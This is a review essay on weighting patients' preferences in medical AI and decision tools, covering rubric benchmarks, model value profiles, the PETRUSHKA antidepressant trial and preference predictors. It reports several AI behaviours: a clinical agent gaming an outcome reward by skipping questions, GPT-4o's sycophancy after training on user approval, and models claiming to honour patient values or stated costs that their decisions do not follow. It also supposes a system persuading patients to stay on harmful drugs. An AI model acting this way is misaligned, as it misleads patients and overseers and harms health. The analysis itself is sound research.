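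Some developers use a reward that a program can calculate, such as whether the model chose the correct action. Murphy and Saenz (2026) tested this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* by training a small medical language model on simulated patients. The model could ask questions, each with a small penalty, before deciding on a medication refill, an emergency or a dose. Rewarding only the final outcome often raised the average score, but the model sometimes learned to decide after a single question and failed in rare high-risk cases. In the emergency task, extra reward for informative questions prevented this, although the test set contained only two high-risk cases. The simulations didn't include patients' preferences, but a model that has learned to skip questions about symptoms may well skip questions about values too.

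### Scores written by physicians

Developers can also score answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry points. OpenAI's HealthBench is the best-known medical example. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. They wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). A criterion can add or subtract points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, and another language model decides whether an answer meets it.

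Suppose the woman choosing between treatments A and B asks a chatbot for advice, and an invented rubric gives 8 points for correct survival figures, 6 for listing the side effects and 5 for telling her to talk to her oncologist. A chatbot that does all three earns 19 points whether or not it asks how she feels about being at home. A physician could add a criterion for asking, but would then have to decide whether it deserves 2 points or 10. If developers train a model on such scores, the points determine how much each criterion counts in its training.

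HealthBench does reward some questions of this kind, because seeking missing context is one of its seven themes. *GAPS* (2025) objects that people set the points without a transparent reason for ranking one criterion above another, and proposes generating criteria from clinical guidelines instead. That would make the scores easier to justify medically, but it would help less with preference-sensitive decisions, since a guideline can't include how much this particular woman minds hospital stays.

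Physicians also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. Differences in how strictly physicians graded accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation had missing context or ambiguous wording, but no higher when the medicine was uncertain. Physicians may fill in missing facts about a patient differently, though missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation. Even perfect agreement would not show that the criteria were given the right points, because these physicians judged only whether an answer met a criterion.

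Patients and physicians may look for different things in an answer. In *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of AI advice on type 2 diabetes, patients rated convenience and accessibility highest, while physicians worried about omitted warnings and misleading framing. The two groups rated different answers, which may explain some of the contrast. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated the same models. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more complete and accurate tended to be harder for lay people to understand.

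*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) collected ratings in a real clinic. Patients mostly rated the system's conversations favourably, and clinicians tended to rate them even higher. More than 20% of patients said they couldn't rate whether the system involved them in treatment decisions, or that the question didn't apply. None of these studies asked patients to trade one outcome for another, but they are a reason not to substitute physicians' scores for patients' own.

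### Users' approval as a reward

OpenAI has tried a version of what seems like an obvious solution, letting users do the rating. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, or too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

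OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Since the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, the episode doesn't show how much harm the new signal did on its own.

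The tests before release didn't reveal the problem. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' approval and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

A thumbs-up comes straight from the user, just as a patient-reported outcome comes straight from the patient. But the user is rating an answer, usually moments after reading it, and the rating gives little information about what happens to them later. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is tired of his blood thinner and wants to stop. He may well approve of an answer that supports him, and if he has a stroke four months later, nobody will go back and change the rating. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on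 the withdrawal, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Asking about symptoms months later would be better, because the answers would reflect the advice's effects. But a chatbot that talks to a patient every day might still raise her wellbeing score by persuading her that she feels fine, which a drug can't do. Developers would need to compare her reports with those of similar patients who didn't use the chatbot, and preferably have someone else collect them.

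Better feedback would also not settle whose preferences the default should follow. OpenAI wrote that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

### Fifty dilemmas for models and physicians

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of these defaults. Its test, VALUEPRISM, consists of 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. The test is built on four standard principles of medical ethics, which have no official ranking. Autonomy means letting patients decide for themselves, beneficence means doing them good, nonmaleficence means not exposing them to harm that a doctor could foresee, and justice means being fair to other patients and the public as well.

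One case concerns a two-day-old baby, born at 25 weeks, who is on a ventilator and has severe bleeding in the brain. She could survive, possibly with severe disability. Her parents want all life-sustaining treatment to continue, while several clinicians worry that it is out of proportion. The options are to insert a new line and continue intensive care, or to remove the breathing tube that day and keep her comfortable. The law and the hospital's policy allow both.

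A language model drafted the cases from published ones. Physicians then reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60, often because the choice depended on medical evidence more than on values. They edited about half of the 50 they kept. Tags record whether each option promotes, violates or is neutral toward each principle. In every case, either option means giving up something on at least one principle.

Chandak and colleagues tested 12 models from 12 companies in January 2026, asking each model about each case ten times. They told the models to act as an experienced physician and recommend one option. Between January and June, 25 US physicians answered the same 50 cases once each. Neither the models nor the physicians saw the tags.

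The physicians often disagreed. Their kappa was 0.244, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of the votes. Chandak and colleagues also calculated entropy, which is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 when the answers split evenly. The physicians' median entropy across cases was 0.855, equivalent to a vote of 18 to 7.

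Eleven of the 12 models gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases (median entropy 0). They were no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians most. When the researchers retested ten of the models without the instruction to choose, about 99% of answers still recommended one of the options.

This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because it sets one model asked ten times against 25 different physicians. A single physician asked ten times might be fairly consistent too. Consistency matters more in a model because so many people use it. Suppose 100,000 patients faced a dilemma that splits the physicians 18 to 7. If each patient asked a randomly chosen physician from the panel, about 28,000 would get the less popular recommendation. If they all asked the same model, they would probably all get the same recommendation.

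### From choices to priorities

Chandak and colleagues inferred each model's priorities from its choices, much as analysts do with discrete choice experiments. They counted a tag as +1 if the option promotes a principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it is neutral, and then subtracted the second option's tags from the first's. If *p* is the share of answers that pick the first option, the model they fitted is

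log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*A·ΔA + *w*B·ΔB + *w*N·ΔN + *w*J·ΔJ,

where each Δ is the difference in tags on one principle and each *w* is the weight of that principle. A final step turns the four weights into shares that add up to 100%. The table shows some of the results.

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians together | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
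| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 12.0% | 68.7% | 13.3% | 5.9% |

To judge whether a model was unusual, the researchers compared how far its shares were from those of the physicians as a group with how far individual physicians' shares were. Eight of the 12 models fell within the distance that covered 95% of the physicians. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) fell outside this limit, and all four gave autonomy much less weight. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the team tested later, fell just inside it. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 cases, so a new version of a model can change the advice without an announced change in values.

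Most models fall within the physicians' range, but that finding is based on overall distance, which doesn't show the direction of the differences. All 12 models gave autonomy a smaller share than the physicians did as a group, and six gave it a smaller share than any of the 25 individual physicians. The finding also depends on the statistical method. In a second analysis that estimated all the profiles jointly, eight of the 12 models each had a probability above 85% of being further from the physicians as a group than 95% of the individual physicians were.

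The models' profiles varied about as much as the physicians' did, but their recommendations were more alike, so asking another model may give a patient less of a second opinion than the variation in profiles suggests. Two models chose the same option in 60% to 92% of cases, depending on the pair, compared with 38% to 82% for two physicians. Some of that difference comes from using each model's most common answer out of ten, which removes random variation that a physician's single answer still contains.

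### How much the profiles can show

The shares depend on the tags, and physicians did not agree closely on how to tag the cases. Eight physicians who had helped to build the test tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags. Their agreement had an alpha of 0.527, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They rarely disagreed about whether an option promoted or violated a principle, but they disagreed more often about whether it affected the principle at all. When Chandak and colleagues recalculated the profiles with the new tags, only six of the 12 models kept the same top principle. The order of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less, with Gemini and Mistral still closest and GPT-5.2 among the three furthest away.

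The shares also make the differences look larger than they are. GPT-5.2's share for beneficence is about 11 times its share for autonomy, but the fitted weights behind those shares imply that it would choose an option promoting only beneficence over one promoting only autonomy about 65% of the time. In practice, it nearly always gives the same answer when a case is repeated, so something other than the four tags must decide many of its recommendations.

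The test is also limited because its reference group consisted of physicians, mostly from academic hospitals, rather than patients. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compares models with human responses, but on a question of medical allocation, not on what patients want for themselves. Chandak and colleagues have published their cases and code, so another team could give the same dilemmas to patients who have faced similar decisions.

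The weight a model gives to autonomy is the closest measure of whether it follows the patient, since each case states what the patient or a representative wants. But a model that gives autonomy a high weight might still trade survival against comfort differently than the patient would. Survival and comfort would both mostly count as beneficence, and the test doesn't weight them separately.

One of the team's checks gives limited evidence of how much patients' stated wishes affect the recommendations. When the team reworded the value-laden phrases in each case without changing the meaning, the recommendations of three models changed less than 9% of the time. When they reversed the meaning, for example by having a patient prefer the other treatment, the recommendations changed 23% of the time. Repeating the question with identical wording changed them 3% of the time. The models therefore responded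 to the content but usually kept the same recommendation. Not all the reversed phrases concerned patients' wishes, so the test can't show how often a model overrode a patient.

### Patients who say what they want

Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested this more directly in a small pilot using two cases from the records of patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu made 13 versions of each case. Twelve each added a different statement, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life", and the other noted that the patient had expressed no preference. Four models answered every version once, which made 104 trials. They also rated each of their own recommendations from 1 (most conservative)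 to 5 (most aggressive).

| Model | Intensity with no stated preference | Average change after a statement | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |

In every trial that included a statement, the models reported that they had acknowledged the patient's values. The intensity changed by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, which is 13% to 27% of the largest possible change of 4 points. The paper's text gives 3% to 7%, which doesn't match its own index.

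Basu sees a gap between the models' acknowledgement of stated preferences and their recommendations. The acknowledgement is weak evidence, because the instructions told the models to take those preferences into account and then to tick a box confirming that they had. Chandak and colleagues found something similar without using such a box. The models' explanations usually mentioned principles on both sides of a dilemma, but their recommendations hardly varied.

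The small changes in intensity are harder to interpret. Four of the 12 statements, such as a request for a simple plan, weren't supposed to change the intensity, so they lower the average change. Claude and Gemini started at an intensity of 2, which could drop by only 1 point for a patient who wanted gentler care. A small change may also be right. Someone with chest discomfort who prefers natural remedies probably still needs a heart test, and a model that dropped it because of his preference would repeat GPT-4o's mistake. No clinician or patient judged how much the recommendations should have changed.

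The direction of the changes is more informative. Gemini's answers did not change in the expected direction for three of the eight statements that should have made a difference, and GPT-5.2's and Claude's did not for two each. The experiment used only two cases and one answer per version, so these counts could easily change in a larger study.

Basu then tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to respond better to the patient's values, using only the chest discomfort case. Without these prompts, the model moved in the expected direction for four of the eight statements. Two prompts each raised this to five, one by making the model score each treatment on several criteria and the other by making it describe its default values first. Asking for the opposite recommendation as a contrast, or giving worked examples, produced larger changes, but no more of them were in the expected direction. Making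 the model list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced its response.

None of these gains was statistically significant. The sixth method used a second prompt to check the recommendation against the patient's values. It made no difference, and could not have, because Basu recorded the checker's comments but never gave them back to the model to revise its advice. Whether a second check helps is still unknown.

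### Costs inferred from diagnoses

A model's description of its own values may be wrong, though asking for one seems simpler than inferring the values. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested whether such descriptions are accurate in diagnosis, where the main trade-off is between missing a disease and raising a false alarm. If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor who must decide should diagnose the disease whenever its probability is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Someone who knows a model's probabilities and its decisions can therefore infer how much weight it gives to each error relative to the other.

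Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5 on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. They asked for the probability of disease in one conversation and, in another, for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then estimated the penalties on possible outcomes that best explained the decisions. Separately, they asked the models what penalties they used.

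The costs the models reported matched 24% to 60% of their decisions, while the inferred costs matched 61% to 82%. The comparison somewhat favours the inferred costs, because the researchers fitted them to those same decisions. Still, a 24% match is poor for a choice among three options. The models generally exaggerated how much worse they considered a missed disease than a false alarm.

The inferred penalties for errors and deferring also varied. In some tasks the models deferred almost every time, as if deferring carried no penalty. Even a small penalty can easily lead to this behavior. If the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed disease and 0.1 for deferring, the best decision is to defer at any probability of disease between 2.5% and 90%. When the researchers included a probability in the prompt, the models became more decisive, so their implied penalties changed although the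 researchers hadn't mentioned any. The models' preferences, like those of people in elicitation experiments, seemed to depend partly on the question.

Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The costs implied by the models' decisions usually moved towards the instructed ones, but often too little or too far. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with the most thinking and in 25% with the least. DeepSeek-R1 made this mistake most often. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but a developer would have to check this from the models' decisions.

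A doctor could run a similar check for the woman with cancer, for whom a month on treatment A is worth about 0.60 of a month on B. After giving the model that figure, the doctor could keep A at 24 months and shorten B step by step from 18. If the model is using her trade-off, it should switch its recommendation to A when B falls below about 14.5 months. If it switches at 17 months, or never recommends B, it is using some other weighting, even if it cites her values to explain its recommendation.

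## Systems that put patients' preferences into the objective

A doctor who tells a language model about a patient's trade-off has to check whether the model's recommendations follow it. Developers can avoid this problem by writing the trade-off into the formula that ranks the treatments. The strongest test of this approach so far is a randomized trial of PETRUSHKA, the online tool for choosing antidepressants. Andrea Cipriani of the University of Oxford and colleagues published the trial in JAMA in 2026.

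Many people stop taking antidepressants early, often because of side effects. Tomlinson, Furukawa and colleagues (2019) noted in the project's plan, *Personalise antidepressant treatment for unipolar depression*, that most prescriptions in UK primary care last less than 30 days, although a proper trial of a drug takes six to eight weeks.

### How PETRUSHKA ranks the drugs

*Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* (Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that predicts, for each drug, how depressed the patient will be after eight weeks, how likely she is to have stopped taking it, and how likely she is to get each of 30 side effects.

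The developers trained models to predict a patient's depression score on fluoxetine, a common antidepressant, using the records of 187,757 patients in England who were taking it. They then used data from 130 trials with about 40,000 participants to estimate the difference between fluoxetine and each other drug for patients with similar characteristics. If the models predict a score of 12 on fluoxetine and another drug lowers the score by 1.5 points more for similar patients, the predicted score on that drug is 10.5.

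A patient using a digital tool for choosing antidepressants picks the side effects she most wants to avoid. The tool scores each drug from 0 to 1, with relief of depression, staying on the drug and side effects each counting for a third. Her answers determine how the side-effect third is divided. If she minds weight gain twice as much as nausea and nothing else bothers her, weight gain counts for two ninths of the score and nausea for one ninth. She and her doctor see the three highest-scoring drugs, without their names, and choose one together. The process takes three minutes, according to the University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes*.

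The patient therefore decides how side effects compare with each other, but not how much they count against relief from depression. Side effects get the same one-third weight for someone who would put up with anything to feel better as for someone who would rather stay mildly depressed than gain weight. They also count twice, because they are one of the main reasons people stop a drug. Ostinelli and colleagues acknowledge that the tool omits some effects that matter to patients, such as emotional blunting. The patient can correct for some of this when she chooses among the three drugs, but only if the drug she would have wanted is one of them.

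### The trial's results

The investigators randomly assigned 540 adults with major depression, at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK, to the tool or to usual care. They excluded, among others, people who had already tried two or more antidepressants for the same episode, according to the trial's entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *Choosing the right antidepressant for people with unipolar depression* (2022). The main outcome was whether patients had stopped the prescribed drug for any reason by eight weeks.

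| Outcome | With the tool | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the drug by 8 weeks | 17% (41 of 241) | 27% (69 of 252) |
| Stopped by 8 weeks because of side effects | 9% | 16% |
| Average depression score at 24 weeks (PHQ-9, 0 to 27) | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Average anxiety score at 24 weeks (GAD-7, 0 to 21) | 4.6 | 5.8 |

About one more patient in ten stayed on the drug with the tool than without it (adjusted relative risk of stopping 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.88). Depression scores did not differ significantly at eight weeks, but at 24 weeks they were 1.92 points lower with the tool after adjustment (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 3.06).

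Tomlinson and colleagues chose stopping treatment as the main outcome because it combines patients' and clinicians' judgements of a drug's benefits and side effects. A patient continues or stops depending on whether she thinks the relief is worth the nausea, so nobody has to choose how to weigh the two for her. The measure is rough, since people also stop because they feel well or forget their tablets. Rewarding an AI system for keeping patients on treatment would be risky, because it could increase its reward by persuading them to keep taking a drug that was harming them.

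The result at 24 weeks is less certain, because only 129 people in each group gave a depression score, fewer than half of those assigned. If the missing patients in usual care averaged 9.2, like those who answered, an average of about 11 among the 142 missing patients in the tool group would eliminate the difference. That is quite possible for people who began the trial at around 16.6. The average difference of 1.92 points is also well below the 5 points that researchers commonly treat as important for one patient, although some people could have benefited much more than the average.

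Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports a clear benefit in primary care, where 16% of patients stopped with the tool and 28% without it, but no significant difference among patients treated by psychiatrists. Gregory Simon, who wrote JAMA's editorial on the trial, suggested that psychiatrists already know the newer drugs well. That may be right, but the trial can hardly show it, because subtracting the primary care figures from the totals leaves only 33 patients treated by psychiatrists. Of these, 5 of the 15 with the tool stopped, as did 3 of the 18 without it.

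### Which part of the tool helped

Patients and doctors in the PETRUSHKA trial knew who was using the tool, and patients who help choose their drug may be more willing to keep taking it. In HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, Cipriani acknowledged that the trial can't separate the effect of a better-matched drug from the effect of patient and doctor deciding together.

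The tool may also have helped by changing which drugs doctors prescribed in general. With it, the most common choices were mirtazapine, escitalopram and vortioxetine, while in usual care they were sertraline, citalopram and fluoxetine. If most people tolerate the first three better, recommending them to everybody might have achieved part of the benefit.

The trial paper, as quoted by the psychiatrist David Gratzer, ruled out double blinding on ethical grounds because a placebo tool would have made random recommendations that could harm people. This is a good objection to random recommendations, but a comparison tool could make sensible ones. It could ask every patient the same questions and then, without anyone in the consultation knowing, replace each patient's answers with the average patient's. Cipriani told HCPLive that the team is designing a double-blind study, and said that separating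 the explanations would require a much larger sample and a different design, such as a factorial trial.

A factorial trial would have four groups:

| | Side-effect weights of the average patient | The patient's own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions for the average patient | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Predictions for this patient | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Everyone would have the same conversation. Comparing groups 2 and 4 with groups 1 and 3 would measure the effect of preferences, and comparing the rows would measure the effect of personal predictions. Investigators would need nearly 2,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting an effect if using patients' own weights lowered the share who stopped from 22% to 17%, a drop half as large as the difference in the PETRUSHKA trial.

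The title of Simon's editorial, "Picking antidepressants—patient preferences beat biomarkers", goes further than the evidence, because the trial didn't test biomarkers and couldn't isolate the effect of preferences. His more careful conclusion, that using preferences offers a benefit at little risk or cost, is easier to defend. A family doctor can reasonably use the whole tool without knowing which part of it works, but a developer who wants to copy only one part needs to know whether that part works by itself.

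### Estimating the weight from a questionnaire

PETRUSHKA's developers fixed the balance between benefits and side effects for everyone. Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, instead estimate it for each patient. Their objective is

U = *w*F + (1 − *w*)S,

where F is how well the treatment works, S is how well the patient tolerates it (higher is better for both), and *w* is the weight she gives to efficacy. They set *w* = Φ(H), where H is her underlying preference and can be any number. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts it to a weight between 0 and 1. An H of 0 gives equal weights, an H of 1 gives efficacy a weight of 0.84, and an H of −1 gives it 0.16.

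The method infers H from patients' answers to a questionnaire by finding the values of H that would make those answers likely. For a yes-or-no question, the log odds of a "yes" are α₀ + α₁H, and the answer gives more information about H when α₁ is large. In Zhong and Wang's simulations, 16% of people with an H of −1 and 99% of those with an H of 1 answer "yes" to the most informative question. The least informative question barely distinguishes the two groups, with 56% and 64% answering "yes".

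The method also handles a series of treatments by working backwards from the last decision, and it allows H to change along the way. Zhong and Wang give the example of a student with epilepsy who accepts a higher risk of seizures, and gives up driving, in order to think clearly at university. After moving to the suburbs, he might want the stronger drug so that he can drive.

The tests of APP-RL used only simulated patients. With two treatments and one decision, it found the best treatment for 87% of patients when it learned from 300 people and for 97% when it learned from 1,000. An earlier method by Emily Butler and colleagues found the best treatment for 71% and 77%, respectively. With two decisions and three treatments at each, APP-RL found the best treatment at both decisions for 82% to 94% of patients, depending on the set-up.

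These results show less about preferences than they seem to. In the one-decision simulations, Zhong and Wang set up the outcomes so that the best treatment depended only on patients' characteristics, not on their preferences. The finished decision tree also sorts patients only by their characteristics, and preferences affect only the rewards used to build it. Two patients with the same characteristics and opposite preferences would therefore get the same recommendation. Under the general theory, developers could also sort patients by their questionnaire answers, which seems essential for a preference-sensitive decision.

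### Two drugs and an uncertain preference

The formula can also score treatments for one patient directly. Suppose drug A scores 0.8 for efficacy and 0.3 for tolerability, and drug B scores 0.5 and 0.7. Then

score of A = 0.8*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.3 + 0.5*w*

score of B = 0.5*w* + 0.7(1 − *w*) = 0.7 − 0.2*w*.

A scores higher than B only if *w* is above 0.57, which corresponds to an H above about 0.18. If the patient's H from the questionnaire is 0, her weights are equal, and B scores 0.60 to A's 0.55.

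The estimate of H also has error. If that error is normally distributed with a standard error of 0.5, there is roughly a 36% chance that her true H is above 0.18 and the system has recommended the wrong drug for her. When that happens, she loses about 0.08 on average, which is more than B's apparent lead. Knowing her H exactly would gain her only about 0.03 on average, because the recommendation is usually already right.

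### Asking again or predicting better

A developer could try to improve this recommendation by learning more about the patient or more about the drugs. Under the assumptions in Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues (2023), a treatment's expected score is the patient's estimated weights multiplied by the treatment's predicted outcomes. *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* proves that the loss from imperfect recommendations depends on the sum of the errors in the weights and the predictions, plus any error carried back from later decisions, so the two ways of improving the recommendation can be compared.

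For the patient choosing between A and B, an error of 0.5 in H changes *w* by about 0.2 and the gap between the drugs' scores by about 0.14. If the predicted difference in efficacy has a standard error of 0.1, an error of that size changes the gap by 0.05, because efficacy has half the weight. Asking her more questions would therefore help more than refining the efficacy estimate, unless the standard error of that estimate were above about 0.28.

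The model PETRUSHKA uses to rank drugs was off by 4.56 points on average when predicting patients' later depression scores on fluoxetine. Such errors affect the ranking only if they differ between drugs. If a patient turns out 4 points more depressed than predicted on every drug, the ranking stays the same.

Repeating the same questionnaire improves the recommendation slowly. Four rounds with independent errors would halve the standard error to 0.25, but if the estimate stayed at 0, the chance of a wrong recommendation would fall only from 36% to 24%. Describing the two drugs' likely effects and asking which she would rather have would be quicker. As in the elicitation experiments, repetition also doesn't correct the error from a question that everyone misreads.

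Asking the patient more questions is pointless when her estimated H is far from the tipping point of 0.18. If the estimate were −1.5, the chance that her true H is above 0.18 would be less than 1 in 1,000, and any remaining doubt would be about the drugs. More questions are also pointless if one drug is better on both outcomes.

*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which questions to ask clinicians. Clinicians compare two possible outcomes for a patient and say which is better. Each time, the method picks the pair that should reveal the most about which treatment people would prefer, even if another pair would reveal more about preferences in general.

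The new method for choosing questions was tested in a simulation comparing levodopa with dopamine agonists, two standard treatments for Parkinson's disease, on 13 outcomes. In the simulation, agonists improved tremor but worsened thinking, more so in older patients. When the treatments differed moderately, 80 questions chosen by the new method gave a mean squared error of 0.0024 in the estimated treatment effect, compared with 0.0053 and 0.0087 for two established methods and 0.0106 for random questions. When the treatments led to almost the same outcomes, the new method had no advantage over the established ones.

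All the answers came from a formula the researchers had invented. Giordani and colleagues want to use preferences from real clinicians instead, and ideally from patients. Few depressed patients would answer 80 questions before getting a prescription, so a panel would probably have to answer most of them in advance, leaving a handful for the patient. The panel's answers could then be a poor guide for a patient with unusual values.

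If nobody can ask the patient anything more, Zitovsky and colleagues suggest using her average estimated preference, picking the treatment that is best for the largest share of her plausible preferences, or picking the one with the best worst case. In the two-drug example, all three methods lead to B. B is better for 64% of her plausible values of H, and within two standard errors of the estimate it never scores below 0.53, while A could score as low as 0.38.

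Their method assumes that the questionnaires capture everything about a patient's preferences that affects both which treatment she gets and how she does afterwards. That assumption often fails in ordinary records, for instance when a doctor picks a gentler drug because of a remark nobody wrote down. The method's simulations imitate BEST, a US trial for at least 600 people with chronic low back pain, which avoids much of this problem by assigning treatments at random. BEST participants make 12 choices between described scenarios, rank three outcomes and rate their satisfaction with treatment, so the trial could eventually show how such methods perform with real answers.

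Other researchers avoid weights. *Optimal treatment regimes for the net benefit of a treatment* (2025) builds treatment rules from outcomes ranked by priority. Methods of this kind compare two patients on the most important outcome and move to the next only if they tie. Ranking outcomes is easier than putting a number on a trade-off, but it can leave the lower-ranked ones with no effect. If efficacy comes first, A beats B for everyone and tolerability never counts, unless the developers treat a gap of 0.3 as a tie. To choose how large a gap counts as a tie, they have to decide how much efficacy to give up for better tolerability, which again puts a number on the trade-off.

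### Patients who cannot speak

None of these methods work for patients who can't answer questions because they are unconscious or have advanced dementia. Usually a relative decides, and in many countries the relative is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out that most people leave no written instructions, and existing ones often don't fit the situation. For example, instructions to withhold resuscitation may not mention a feeding tube.

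Relatives often guess wrong about what a patient would want. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which patients and their chosen decision-makers answered the same hypothetical questions, and found that the decision-makers correctly predicted the patients' answers 68% of the time. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a review that found errors in about a third of cases. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, however, describes relatives as no more reliable than chance.

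That is too harsh if chance means tossing a coin, but a coin toss is a low baseline. If 70% of people would refuse a ventilator in some situation, someone who always guesses "refuse" is right 70% of the time without knowing anything about the patient. In 2000 William Smucker and colleagues found that guessing the most common choice predicted elderly patients' decisions about life-sustaining treatment as well as their chosen decision-makers did.

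*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea of a patient preference predictor to 2007 and the formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. They suggested surveying many people about their background, health, values and choices in various medical situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would want. It might, for example, predict a 74% chance that the patient would refuse a ventilator. Rid and Wendler argued that for the average person this would be at least as accurate as asking relatives.

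Balch, Chatham and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, found only theoretical discussions of such predictors, so they reviewed 68 studies of a related task. These studies used machine learning to predict how patients who could still answer would rate their health after surgery or another medical event. Performance was "overall poor to moderate". The studies usually measured how often a model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. The best models averaged 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. Patients' own earlier ratings were usually among the most useful inputs. Only six studies checked whether the models were fair to different groups.

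Balch and colleagues reason that if we knew how a patient would rate her life after a treatment, we would know whether she would want it. That inference is doubtful, because two people who would give the same rating may accept very different risks to reach that outcome. Predicting the rating is still useful as a part of the objective separate from the patient's preference.

Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized predictor in 2024. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes it as a language model that developers train further on one patient's digital footprint, such as her social media posts. Training on her own data answers one of the main objections to the original predictor, which is that a decision about her should follow her own values rather than statistics about people of her age, race or income.

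The critics' title poses a dilemma for the new version. If the patient wrote to her sister that she would never want to live on a ventilator, the sister can show the doctor the message. If she wrote only about football and her garden, it is hard to see how a model would learn her views on ventilators. The dilemma is less convincing when the evidence is scattered. Twenty years of messages might contain dozens of remarks about dependence, pain and a dying parent, and few relatives would have time or composure to read them all in an emergency. A model could at least find the remarks and show them to the family, who could check them more easily than a prediction alone.

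*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends personalized prediction partly by arguing that relatives are often inaccurate and find these decisions very stressful. Their errors leave room for improvement, but they don't show that a model would do better. The kidney experiments give some reason to doubt that it would, because models trained on the same person's choices in different sessions agreed only slightly more often than models of different people.

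People also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. The paper argues that this limits relatives as much as software, and adds that research has yet to show whether AI predicts as well as relatives do. A fair test would ask patients who can still speak what they want, compare their answers with the model's predictions, relatives' predictions and the most common choice, and ask the patients again some months later. It would also need to include situations in which people disagree, because if 95% of patients want antibiotics for a curable infection, a method that always predicts "yes" will be right 95% of the time.

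Even a good predictor would be a poor substitute for asking patients while they can still answer. If the doctor of the woman choosing between treatments A and B records which trade-off she prefers and why, and asks again when her condition changes, her family will have less to guess if she later loses the ability to speak.

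## Arguments over who should set the trade-off

A record of how a patient weighs comfort against survival affects an AI system's advice only if someone has decided the system should follow it. This approach has serious defenders, but so do the alternatives, in which developers set the weights themselves, take them from public surveys, or leave them out and have the system only predict what will happen.

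### One endpoint for every patient

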